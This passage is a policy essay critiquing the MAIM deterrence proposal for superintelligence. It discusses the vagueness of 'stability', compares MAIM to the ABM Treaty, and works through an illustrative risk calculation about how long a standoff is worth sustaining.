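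MAIM is also vague about what "stability" means. The word can mean that neither side attacks the other's data centres, that neither wins the race, or that nobody builds an uncontrollable system. A government could achieve the first by building superintelligence in secret, but that would defeat the other two.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that Hendrycks and colleagues describe the standoff as "not meant to persist for decades". They expect governments to accept inspection while it lasts, because a country that shows what it is doing gives its rivals less reason to attack. The standoff would then have bought time for a safer way of developing AI. The framers of the ABM Treaty also promised to work towards general disarmament, but the treaty lasted 30 years without bringing it about.

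An AI standoff is less likely to last that long. Faster research would leave less time to detect a dangerous project, and if such a project came to need fewer chips, a government could hide it more easily. The standoff might therefore collapse before it could become permanent or lead to an agreement.

Whether buying time is worthwhile depends on how governments use it. Suppose building a superintelligence today would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, each year of standoff carries a 1 per cent risk of a disastrous war, and safety research reduces the remaining risk from superintelligence by a tenth each year. Waiting about eight years would then minimise the total risk, lowering it to about 16 per cent. If the research achieved nothing, the same wait would raise the total risk to 26 per cent.
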